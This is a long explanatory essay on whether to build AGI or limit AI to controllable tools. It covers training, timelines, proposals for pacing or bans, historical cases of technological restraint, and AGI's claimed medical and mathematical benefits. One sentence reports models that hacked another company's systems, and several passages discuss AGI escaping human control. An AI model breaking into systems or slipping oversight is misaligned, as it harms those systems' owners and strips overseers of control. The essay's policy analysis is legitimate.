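# Whether to build general AI that outperforms humans or steer AI development toward human benefit

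## What is the choice, and how close is it?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks and can act on its own. Several of the world's largest technology companies are trying to build it. Some also aim to build superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans and human organisations in nearly every domain. Supporters expect new medicines, faster science and a much richer world, while critics expect lost jobs and a dangerous concentration of power. Many critics also fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's ability to shape its future. The two sides disagree about whether to let the companies go ahead, slow them down, forbid the final stages of development, or get them to build something more limited.

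### How developers make a model, and why it can surprise them

A modern AI model starts as a neural network, a mathematical structure containing billions or trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training program tunes the weights, instead of developers writing instructions for the model's tasks as they would for a conventional program.

To train a language model, a program gives the network a stretch of text, and the network assigns a probability to every word fragment that might come next. The program then calculates a penalty, usually −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the fragment that actually came next. The penalty is almost zero when p is close to 1, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01. The program works out whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the penalty, adjusts all the weights slightly in those directions, and moves on to the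 next stretch of text.

This takes an enormous amount of calculation, or compute, which developers count in FLOP (single arithmetic operations). In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) put the total for the leading models of the time at 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. If everyone on Earth did one sum every five seconds without a break, finishing would take around a billion years.

In a second round of training, people and other AI systems score the model's answers, and the training program adjusts the model to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers then give the model tools, such as web search and the ability to run code, and add software that lets it work through a long problem or check another copy's work. The most capable systems at any given time are called frontier models.

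Developers who follow this procedure don't know exactly what they have made. To predict text by chemists, lawyers and programmers, a network has to learn some chemistry, law and programming, and it acquires abilities that nobody specified. Aguirre gives the example of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, which gained many skills its trainers had neither predicted nor intended. Inspecting the weights helps only a little, because nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code.

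A chess program's moves are unpredictable too, since anyone who could foresee them could beat it, but it will only ever play chess. A general model can also surprise us in which tasks it can do and what it will try. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*).

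Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably aim at what its developers, its users or people in general want. Those groups can want different things, so a system can be aligned in more than one way. Aguirre contrasts an obedient system, which does what its user asks, with a "sovereign" one, which follows its own goals in the broad interest of humanity. Developers can train either kind to behave well and check whether it does, but finding out what aims lie behind the behaviour is much harder.

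### Three scales instead of one

"Human-level" is a poor yardstick for AI because people's abilities differ hugely, and AI is far better than people at some tasks but worse at others. The meaning of the term AGI has broadened as a result. For example, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly defined it as AI that brings in $100 billion for OpenAI.

Aguirre instead proposes scoring a system on three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (range of tasks) and intelligence (competence at those tasks). AGI would score high on all three, a combination that Aguirre still considered unique to humans in March 2025. Four familiar kinds of system show that a system can score high on one property and low on another.

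| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Low: it picks moves in a game someone else sets up | Very low: one game | Superhuman at that game |
| Self-driving car | High, on the road | Low: driving only | Enough to handle traffic |
| Chatbot | Low: it answers, and the user acts | High | High in many subjects |
| Agent of 2026 | Fairly high, with people supervising | High, for work on a computer | High but uneven |

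The hard case in the table is the agent, an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps without a person directing each action. Autonomy lagged behind the other two properties for years, partly because errors compound over many steps. If a job has twenty steps and a system gets each one right 97% of the time, it finishes the whole job correctly only about half the time (0.97^20 ≈ 0.54).

Agents have since become reliable enough for companies to use them in large numbers. In August 2026, about 30,000 at a time were doing research and engineering on the busiest internal platform at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. But a test from that November, listed in *Our latest work* by the research group Epoch AI, counts against calling them AGI. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met its standard for employees.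 The six included Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch AI's capability index. On that evidence, the agents of late 2026 are close to the overlap but not fully inside it.

Where the overlap begins depends on how capable a system must be to count as AGI. Aguirre reserves "full" AGI for systems that match or exceed top experts in essentially everything, which no single person does. Most people who use the term set a lower threshold.

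### Four options, two questions

Full speed means letting companies build AGI and superintelligence as fast as money and chips allow, with few new rules. President Donald Trump came close to this position in September 2026, when he called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected the idea of new rules, as Ghaffary reported. Much of the case for speed rests on rivalry, in which each developer or state speeds up for fear that another will get there first. States most fear a rival gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overpower everyone else.

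Under slower development, or pacing, developers still aim to build general AI that outperforms humans, but they deliberately slow the gains in capability so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for this in an essay on 12 September 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI backed the call, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Their agreement was limited, since Amodei wanted government regulation, while OpenAI's Sam Altman argued that companies would pace themselves. Anthropic had also said that June that it would slow or pause only if rivals at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent*.

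A ban on the last steps would allow AI development up to some line and prohibit anything beyond it. Aguirre wants governments to draw that line short of AGI, partly through legal caps on compute. A ban can be temporary. A moratorium is an agreed halt to a defined kind of AI development until stated conditions are met. The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause and the 2025 statement against building superintelligence both called for roughly this kind of halt.

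The remaining option is for companies to build Tool AI instead. They would limit at least one of the AI's autonomy, breadth and capability so that people can direct and correct it, while keeping as much as possible of the others. For example, an AI research assistant can know a great deal of chemistry without being free to order reagents and run the laboratory.

Pacing concerns how fast to develop AI, while tool AI concerns what kind to develop, and a society can choose the two separately. It could fund medical tools at top speed. It could also approach superintelligence slowly, over thirty years, and still end up with a machine that nobody controls. A ban on the last steps sets a stopping point but leaves open how quickly to approach it and what engineers should do in the meantime. Asking whether someone is for or against AI therefore reveals little about their position. Amodei, for example,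 runs a company that builds frontier models and wants the frontier to move more slowly. Aguirre wants a prohibition and also wants AI tools powerful enough to transform medicine and science.

The two questions affect each other in practice. Aguirre's version of tool AI has a general-purpose model at its core with guaranteed controls around it, so some progress towards safe tools is also progress towards AGI. Competition affects what companies build as well as how fast they build it. A system that needs a human supervisor costs its owner a salary, so a company in a hurry has a reason to prefer the more autonomous design.

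### Where the framing came from

The contrast between building intelligence and steering it owes a lot to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Aguirre co-founded. In January 2015 the institute released an open letter on "robust and beneficial" AI. Its more than 150 original signatories included Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell. They assumed that AI would grow more capable, and asked for research to make sure it would do what people want. An attached agenda divided this research into four areas: verification (checking that a system matches its design), validity (checking that the design was right to begin with), security, and control (being able to repair a system that turns out to be faulty). The letter didn't propose slowing down or leaving anything unbuilt, so people who feared superintelligence could sign alongside people, such as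 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who thought the press had fixated on the dangers.

Two years later the institute held a conference at Asilomar in California, which produced 23 principles. According to the first, the goal of AI research should be "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". This was more precise because it stated what to avoid as well as what to pursue. The last principle still permitted superintelligence if it served widely shared ethical ideals and all of humanity.

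Aguirre's essay of March 2025 removed most of that room. Its central claim is that people could not control AI that is autonomous, general and smarter than they are, so directing AI towards human benefit means not building that kind, at least until the science and the institutions are ready. Over ten years, the framing had shifted from making AI beneficial to holding that some kinds of AI cannot be beneficial yet.

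The companies see AGI as the way to benefit humanity, so they don't accept that there is a choice between the two. OpenAI's charter gives its aim as "artificial general intelligence that benefits all of humanity", and DeepMind's mission was to "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". On this view, steering away from AGI would also mean giving up benefits such as cures for disease. Aguirre replies that AI tools can provide the same benefits, and that AGI would absorb power rather than grant it to whoever built it.

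Much of this disagreement is factual. It depends on whether there are large benefits that only AGI could bring, and on whether anyone could steer an AGI once it existed. A company's charter doesn't help answer the second question, because it is evidence only of what the founders intended. Both camps can cite AI's recent results in mathematics and science, one as an early sign of AGI and the other as evidence of how much AI can achieve before AGI.

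### How near the decision is

Forecasts have shifted back and forth. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2027. They considered that the single most likely year, though their median estimates were later. By the end of December 2025, their group, the AI Futures Project, had pushed its date for superintelligence back to 2034, according to The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’*. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then brought forward Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human software staff, from late 2029 to mid 2028.

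The biggest jump came on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their test is whether a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human team working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. Such a system would meet almost any definition of AGI.

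A report published five days earlier by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, changed their minds more than anything else. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. They found that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that help from AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that the speed-up due to AI was 1.7-fold. Less than three months before, the chance of that had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model.

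They then estimated the date in several ways. Extending the trend in Anthropic's automation figures gives late 2027, and extending staff reports of their own speed-up gives mid-2028. In the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate, the median date is February 2027. The median is later if the runs must also fit the slower pace of May 2026. The rough agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because so much of the input comes from one company. Anthropic also redacted parts of METR's report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that this makes the work harder to check.

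The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) takes the evidence seriously but doesn't go as far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and worried that others were treating a real possibility as the expected outcome.

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces their more capable successors, underlies all these dates. In September 2026, Anthropic published its first figures on how far this has gone, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Its prototype index runs from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where AI finds a problem, solves it and deploys the solution with no human in the loop. Mint reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Leading means working at level AL4, where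 the model does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work now involves AI at least as a close collaborator, but none of it has reached AL5.

Such figures need careful interpretation. Staff using Anthropic's strongest internal model told METR that it made them about 12 times as productive, yet the models were improving only about twice as fast. Some of that gap probably exists because staff overestimated their gains, which were reported partly through informal Slack polls. The rest may well exist because research also has to wait for computing time and for experiments to finish. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly acknowledges that an eightfold rise in lines of code written per engineer is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. METR also found that people still direct the research and use AI mostly as an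 assistant.

Even so, governments may struggle to make this choice in time. By Aguirre's count, the European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to taking effect. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives at the end of 2027, governments will have less than a third of that time to act.

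## Is AGI inevitable, or have societies held back from valuable technologies before?

Governments can decide whether AGI gets built only if it isn't inevitable. Many people who build AI think it is. Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, argued in a blog post that people will invent roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever they choose. On that view, a company can either hasten full automation or wait for somebody else to bring it about. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago quotes the post at length and disputes it section by section.

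### The argument and its weak points

The argument has four steps:

1. AGI is possible.
2. It would be enormously valuable to whoever had it.
3. Many companies and states could build it, so one builder's refusal would not stop the rest.
4. Therefore someone will build it.

Critics dispute different steps in the argument that AGI is inevitable. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes a mixed group of "skeptics" who doubt that AI can meet expectations. Among other things, they dispute whether anything non-biological can be intelligent. That doubt has become hard to sustain. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an Anthropic mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. Aguirre, who wants governments to prohibit AGI, accepts that it is possible.

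Fisher and Severini attribute another part of the disagreement to time frames. The prediction that AGI is inevitable includes no date, so it would be correct whether AGI arrived in 2027 or 2090, but the difference would matter a great deal to a government.

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, disputes the second step. If an AGI would probably kill everyone, including the people who built it, then it has no value to them and they have no economic incentive to build it, though they might still do so by mistake. But Grace also reports that the median machine-learning researcher in surveys put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 5–10%. Many founders would accept that risk for a large enough reward, especially if they thought their own odds were better than average. So Grace's argument works against the second step only if the risk is much higher than that and the builders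 know it.

Aguirre denies the third step, because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips. Drago adds that talent is scarce too. Meta reportedly had to raise its offer to one researcher from $1 billion to $1.5 billion before he accepted. The point about talent has weakened since Drago made it in 2025, because AI now does a growing part of the research.

The inference that somebody will build any technology that is valuable and buildable rests on history. Mechanize's evidence is that separate civilisations keep arriving at the same inventions. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, currency and standing armies. Drago replies that the peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on children's toys but never on carts, although they built wide paved roads. Mechanize also makes a narrower claim, that restraint fails whenever a technology offers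 a quick and overwhelming advantage that nothing else provides. It dismisses nuclear power as a test of this claim because coal and gas can substitute for it, and names nuclear weapons as the true test.

Drago objects that this claim can't be falsified, because Mechanize can say that any technology left unbuilt was never decisive. That is a fair complaint about how Mechanize uses the claim, but the claim can be tested by looking at how valuable people thought a technology was before anyone gave it up.

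The belief that AGI is inevitable also becomes self-fulfilling if so many legislators hold it that nobody tries to stop AGI. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses repeatedly treated AI's advance as unstoppable. Senator Richard Blumenthal then used the same assumption to argue that a pause was unfeasible.

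### How common restraint is

Grace argues more broadly that the world "barely pursues any technologies". She lists valuable technologies that safety or ethical worries have slowed, including nuclear energy, geoengineering, human genetic modification and vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. US regulators barred human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, which shows that societies can hold back a technology and that doing so can cause harm. Progress is often slow even without opposition. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939.

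Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, has collected such cases more systematically, in a working list of about 160 candidates. Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) describes some of them, including radiological "death dust", which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned, and Edward Teller's design for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas thinks people undercount restraint because cancelled weapons are less memorable than ones that exist. People also tend to assume afterwards that a cancelled project could never have worked.

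It is just as easy to count too many delays as restraint. Maas's list of delays includes the electric car, which lost out in the early 1900s partly because buyers saw petrol engines as more masculine. But batteries were also poor, and remained so for most of a century. Maas accepts that in some cases people stopped because a project looked too expensive or unworkable. A long list therefore shows that technologies don't arrive automatically, but we can't use it to estimate how often people give up something they believe to be both feasible and hugely valuable. Looking closely at a few cases is a better way to study that.

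### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice together DNA from different organisms, and some worried about what would happen if a modified microbe infected a researcher or escaped. In 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues to stop two types of experiment. As *Trust in Science* recounts, one type put genes for antibiotic resistance or bacterial toxins into DNA that could copy itself. The other joined self-copying DNA to DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer.

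The moratorium was voluntary and short. In February 1975 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers, physicians and journalists present, and agreed to resume most of the work under conditions. According to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, they decided that researchers should build containment into the design of an experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health turned these principles into guidelines and made compliance a condition of funding. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) points out that companies that took no federal money also followed the guidelines.

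Not everyone had wanted to wait. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* quotes Francis Black of Yale warning, at an earlier Asilomar meeting, that safety precautions would mean fewer grants and slower progress against cancer. The delay turned out to do little harm. The early fears proved greatly exaggerated, regulators loosened the rules, and the field went on to produce human insulin and new vaccines.

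Biologists gave up some experiments for a few months. Asilomar is therefore a good precedent for pausing work until rules exist, but a poor one for never building a technology. It worked partly because biologists could continue their research in sealed laboratories and learn there whether their fears were justified. A pause in AI would need a similar way to study a dangerous system while keeping it contained.

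Asilomar's rules were unusually easy to relax. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys treaties from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and finds none that specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty.

### Human cloning

After scientists in Edinburgh cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, President Bill Clinton halted federal funding for research on cloning people, and other governments took similar steps. Enthusiasts thought these restrictions were pointless. Karpf's *The myth of technological inevitability* quotes the physicist Richard Seed in a 1998 issue of *Wired* magazine, saying, "If I don't do it, someone else will." The magazine's February 2001 cover predicted a human clone within twelve months. One biotech executive called human cloning "too bloody easy" and thought it had probably happened already.

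A quarter of a century later, nobody has cloned a person, according to *Legal, ethical and moral dilemma of human cloning* (Lin, 2026). Governments managed this without a binding world treaty. France and Germany asked the United Nations for one in 2001, but countries disagreed over whether it should also cover cloning embryos for research. *The global governance of human cloning* (Langlois, 2017) describes the result, a vaguely worded declaration in 2005 that 84 states supported and 34 opposed, with 37 abstaining. UNESCO then spent four years considering a convention and dropped the idea in 2011.

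National bans did much to prevent human cloning, and Karpf attributes the rest to the ordinary constraints of scientific work. Cloning Dolly the sheep took 277 attempts, so a rogue team would have had to deceive its ethics board through hundreds of failures, find someone to pay for them, and accept that every member's career would be over if the secret came out.

Restraint on human cloning is the best evidence against "if I don't, someone else will", since people said that about cloning and were wrong. But the incentive was weak, because few people wanted a cloned child and no army or industry needed one. The restraint may also face new tests. Futurism's *A Startup Has Been Quietly Pitching Cloned Human Bodies* relays a report that the founders of R3 Bio had pitched "brainless" human clones as replacement bodies. The company denies any intention of making human clones.

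### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members, now 188 states, promise not to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons. Each state enforces the ban through its own laws. As *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) explains, the convention has no formal mechanism to verify that members comply.

The Soviet Union exploited that gap by signing the convention and then secretly expanding its weapons programme, largely through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and Moscow did not admit to the programme until 1992, under Boris Yeltsin.

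Imperiale and Casadevall still count the convention as a success, because there is no documented case since 1975 of one state attacking another with a biological agent. It has succeeded by that measure, but it failed to stop the Soviet programme from developing weapons. That failure matters more for AGI, because developing AGI may itself be dangerous. An AI that pursues its own goals might act without an order, whereas a stockpile of anthrax does nothing until someone releases it.

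The ban was also fairly easy to accept, though the Soviet Union still violated it. Sharpe notes in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* that the United States had already ended its offensive programme, that armies had more effective weapons, and that nobody stood to make money.

### Nuclear weapons

After the Second World War, the great powers briefly but seriously discussed avoiding a nuclear arms race. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), influential figures even considered giving up the American monopoly. The talks failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. One lesson researchers draw is that rivals will never consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's lead.

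Limits came later and were partial. The 1963 test-ban treaty stopped the superpowers testing in the atmosphere, so they tested underground. The 1967 Outer Space Treaty kept nuclear weapons out of orbit. States have considered or begun between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes, by Maas's count, and abandoned most of them, though nine countries have nuclear weapons today.

The history of the atomic bomb supports both sides. Mechanize is right that nobody prevented it, and the inevitability argument needs only one builder. But some states that could have built the bomb didn't, which undercuts the idea that states always take an overwhelming military advantage when they can. Which of these facts matters for AGI depends on the source of the danger. If the first AGI could escape control or give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, limiting the spread afterwards would be too late, but if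 the danger grows with the number and power of such systems, late limits would still be worth a lot.

### The conditions for restraint, applied to AGI

These cases, together with the features that Maas and Sharpe pick out, suggest seven conditions that make restraint easier.

| Condition | Where it helped | AGI in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Little profit in going ahead | Human cloning, biological weapons | Not met: the prize is a share of the world's economic output |
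| No income along the way | Human cloning | Not met: each model earns money before the next one exists |
| A good substitute | Biological weapons, atmospheric nuclear tests | Disputed: it depends on how much tool AI can do |
| Few producers | Nuclear weapons | Partly met: few firms make the chips, but anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them |
| Visible violations | Atmospheric nuclear tests, weapons in orbit | Partly met: big data centres are hard to hide, better algorithms are not |
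| Moral revulsion | Human cloning, biological weapons | Weak: many people fear AGI, but they like the products that lead to it |
| Danger to whoever breaks the rule | Recombinant DNA | Disputed: builders disagree about the odds |

AGI doesn't clearly meet any of the seven conditions. It falls furthest short on profit, because companies hope to capture a share of world output, which Aguirre puts at $100 trillion a year. In that respect, cloning and biological weapons are weak precedents for holding back AGI.

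Nuclear weapons are the closest match to AGI because they are the only one of the four technologies that offered its owner enormous power. Revulsion didn't contain them very well. The difficulty of making bomb fuel and the ability of other countries to detect tests helped much more. The nearest equivalent for AGI is the supply of advanced chips, so most detailed proposals to limit AGI start there.

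Controlling chips may not be enough, however. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) warns that better algorithms could sharply reduce the compute needed for a given capability, and proposes banning some research as well. One of its precedents is encryption, where US arms-export rules limited private development and use until 1996, so a government can hold back mathematics for a time. But that restriction ended just as online commerce was giving companies a reason to want encryption, and AI companies already have a commercial reason to want better algorithms.

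Four cases are a small sample, and they may make restraint look more achievable than it is. Sharpe notes that many successful agreements date from 1963 to 1975, a period that may have been unusually good for cooperation. Maas set out to argue against pessimism, but he says the features that helped in the past are weaker or missing for AI, and he treats restraint as a backup strategy. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, a later essay, supports significant effort towards restraint but rejects the idea that safety researchers should drop their technical work to pursue it.

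### A dissent from inside the industry

On 22 November 2026, the day after news of the Riemann proof, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence is arriving. He expected AI to become capable of automating all AI research, and found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unrestricted recursive self-improvement. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reports that Wang also accused the industry of "a particular form of lazy thinking", the belief that superintelligence is inevitable and that making it safe is the only problem left.

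The next day, in a follow-up reproduced by ETV Bharat, Wang added that other labs' leaders had already said much of this, and that his own point was "this path is not inevitable". He cited Meta's decision to delay the launch of its AI product Muse by months, and Mark Zuckerberg's call for every lab to devote most of its compute to customers instead of recursive self-improvement.

Wang's statement is notable because he heads Meta Superintelligence Labs and has strong commercial reasons to agree that someone will build the technology anyway. But he committed Meta to very little. Common Dreams reported that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, complained on social media that Wang had named no alternative and had not said that Meta would slow down or that governments should require it to. Fithian proposed that companies immediately stop training new frontier models and that a deal be negotiated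 with China. Delaying a product by a few months shows that a company can choose to wait, but it falls far short of giving up the goal.

The obvious objection to Wang is that too much money is at stake. When Aguirre wrote in early 2025, companies were already investing hundreds of billions of dollars a year in AI, which adds up to trillions within a few years. He compared the people and money involved to a dozen Manhattan Projects. Nobody had invested nearly as much in cloning or anthrax. Even Sharpe, who thinks societies can refuse AGI, concedes that the economic and military incentives to build it might be far greater than those for technologies banned in the past.

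This is a strong reason to expect restraint to be harder than ever, but it doesn't show that restraint is impossible, because the money is there as a result of decisions people made. Drago points out that OpenAI began as a nonprofit whose donors expected no return, and that Google published the design behind modern language models even though keeping it secret would have been more profitable. Investors also respond to law. They have little reason to pay for a data centre whose main purpose may soon be illegal, just as few investors wanted to pay for 277 attempts at a human clone.

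However, investors have to believe the law is coming, and governments have to be able to enforce it. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore treats the ability to restrain AI as something governments can lose. To keep that ability, they would need to know where AI chips are before deciding whether to stop anyone from using them.

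## What would AGI bring that narrower AI could not?

People give up a technology more easily when something else does the same job. The substitute for AGI would be narrower AI, either specialised scientific software or broader models that act only under close supervision. The case for building AGI therefore depends on benefits that these substitutes couldn't deliver, or would deliver much later. Supporters of AGI usually cite medicine first.

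### A "country of geniuses"

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) makes the best-known version of this case. Amodei dislikes the term AGI, but the "powerful AI" he describes would qualify. It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and it can do anything a person can do through a computer, including ordering materials and directing laboratory staff. It works alone on tasks that last for weeks. The hardware that trained it could run millions of copies, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, which Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

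He thinks that about one major discovery a year drives more than half of all progress in biology, and that many of these discoveries are tools for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR gene editing, genome sequencing and mRNA vaccines. He guesses that a large supply of talented researchers would make such discoveries at least ten times as often. If so, 50 to 100 years of progress would fit into the 5 to 10 years after powerful AI arrives. He expects this progress to include prevention or treatment for nearly all natural infectious diseases, a fall of perhaps 95% in cancer, and a human lifespan of about 150 years.

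The argument depends on the tenfold increase, and Amodei gives several reasons to expect it. The same few scientists often make more than one of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many discoveries could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into an editing tool. Some of the biggest advances came from small projects that nobody thought were promising, so money wasn't the main constraint. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so many teams could pursue them at once.

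I wouldn't put much weight on the first two reasons.

Scientists who have made one great discovery also attract the best students and equipment, so skill alone doesn't explain repeat success. CRISPR took so long partly because biologists lacked data. They recognised it as a defence against viruses only once they had enough viral DNA sequences to compare it with, and even a genius could not have looked those up in 1990.

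Amodei accepts that there are limits to what intelligence can achieve. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, some data doesn't exist yet, some systems are too chaotic to predict, and laws and habits restrict what people do. More intelligence adds little when something else is the limit, just as hiring more pilots does little for an air force that has run out of planes. He expects these limits to dominate at first and AI to find ways around many of them later, for example by replacing animal experiments with laboratory tests. But he is very sceptical that AI could bring a century of progress in one year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

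In September, Amodei (2026) asked the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but repeated there that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still called a halt undesirable as well as infeasible, partly because of these benefits. If he is right about medicine, any delay, including the one he proposes, will lead to deaths that AI could have prevented.

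### What specialised systems have done

AlphaFold is the standard example of how much a narrow system can achieve. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding one shape in a laboratory could take months or years. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on roughly 170,000 shapes that laboratories had published. Given a new chain, the software collects similar chains from other species and looks for positions that tend to change together, since these often touch in the folded protein. It then predicts where each atom sits and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

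In a 2020 contest, many of AlphaFold's predictions of protein structures were about as accurate as laboratory measurements, and its creators won a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But AlphaFold can't choose a disease to study or order a reagent. AlphaProteo, a later DeepMind system that is just as narrow, designs new proteins that attach to a chosen target.

Amodei cites both as proof that AI can beat human biologists at important problems, while admitting that AlphaFold is "a narrow tool in a narrow domain". That makes them awkward evidence for AGI, since biologists got the benefit without it. But protein folding was unusually convenient for AI because scientists had already defined the problem exactly, spent decades collecting thousands of solved examples, and agreed on how to score a prediction. Amodei wants AI to do that earlier work too, by inventing the measurements and running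 the experiments that produce the data.

AlphaEvolve, another DeepMind system, falls somewhere in between. A language model writes programs, a separate scorer rates their results, and the system keeps and modifies the best programs. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. The system slightly improved on the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other 8. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought an expert could have reached any one of these results with a few months' work.

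AlphaEvolve can tackle only problems for which someone can write a program to score the solutions. Yet it uses a general language model to propose ideas, and that model worked better when mathematicians added encouraging phrases like "You can do this" to the prompts. A system that does a narrow task can therefore still depend on a general model.

### What the general models of 2026 did

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which for large enough values of s is the sum 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s and so on. Mathematicians extend the function to complex numbers, and the hypothesis is that all its zeros, apart from the well-understood ones at negative even integers, have a real part of exactly 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread out. If the hypothesis is true, the standard estimate of how many primes lie below x is never wrong by much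 more than √x.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a 17-million-line proof that he wrote with Claude in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported that the Lean and Mathlib communities ran the proof through several independent checkers and certified it within a day.

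Alpöge says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that he steered the project towards a promising approach, and that Claude then made advances that went beyond his command of some of the mathematics. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes an earlier attempt, in which a staff member who wasn't a mathematician asked Claude to take "a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude ran about 60 subagents, wrote code and checked ideas numerically. It didn't find a proof, but it raised the share of zeros proven to lie on the critical line.

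This is fairly good evidence that generality helped. Nobody built a system just for the Riemann hypothesis, as DeepMind built AlphaFold for protein structures. Anthropic also used what it calls a "general-purpose internal research model" to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, which took 11 days. Planning, programming and dividing up work are general skills, and so is knowing many fields, which matters for a problem that touches algebraic geometry, random matrices and quantum physics. In OpenAI's October proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating found many ideas that people had "toyed with" but never managed to combine. According to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026), his first impression of the full proof was that it looked completely different.

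But a model can be general across mathematics and code without being general across everything. Training an equally large model on mathematics and programming alone, and seeing whether it does as well, would settle the matter, but no company has published that experiment. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects, so the same models might struggle to plan a wedding. Alessandro Maria Masullo has also written a rival 900-page draft without AI, which mathematicians are still working through. If it holds up, AI wasn't necessary for this result.

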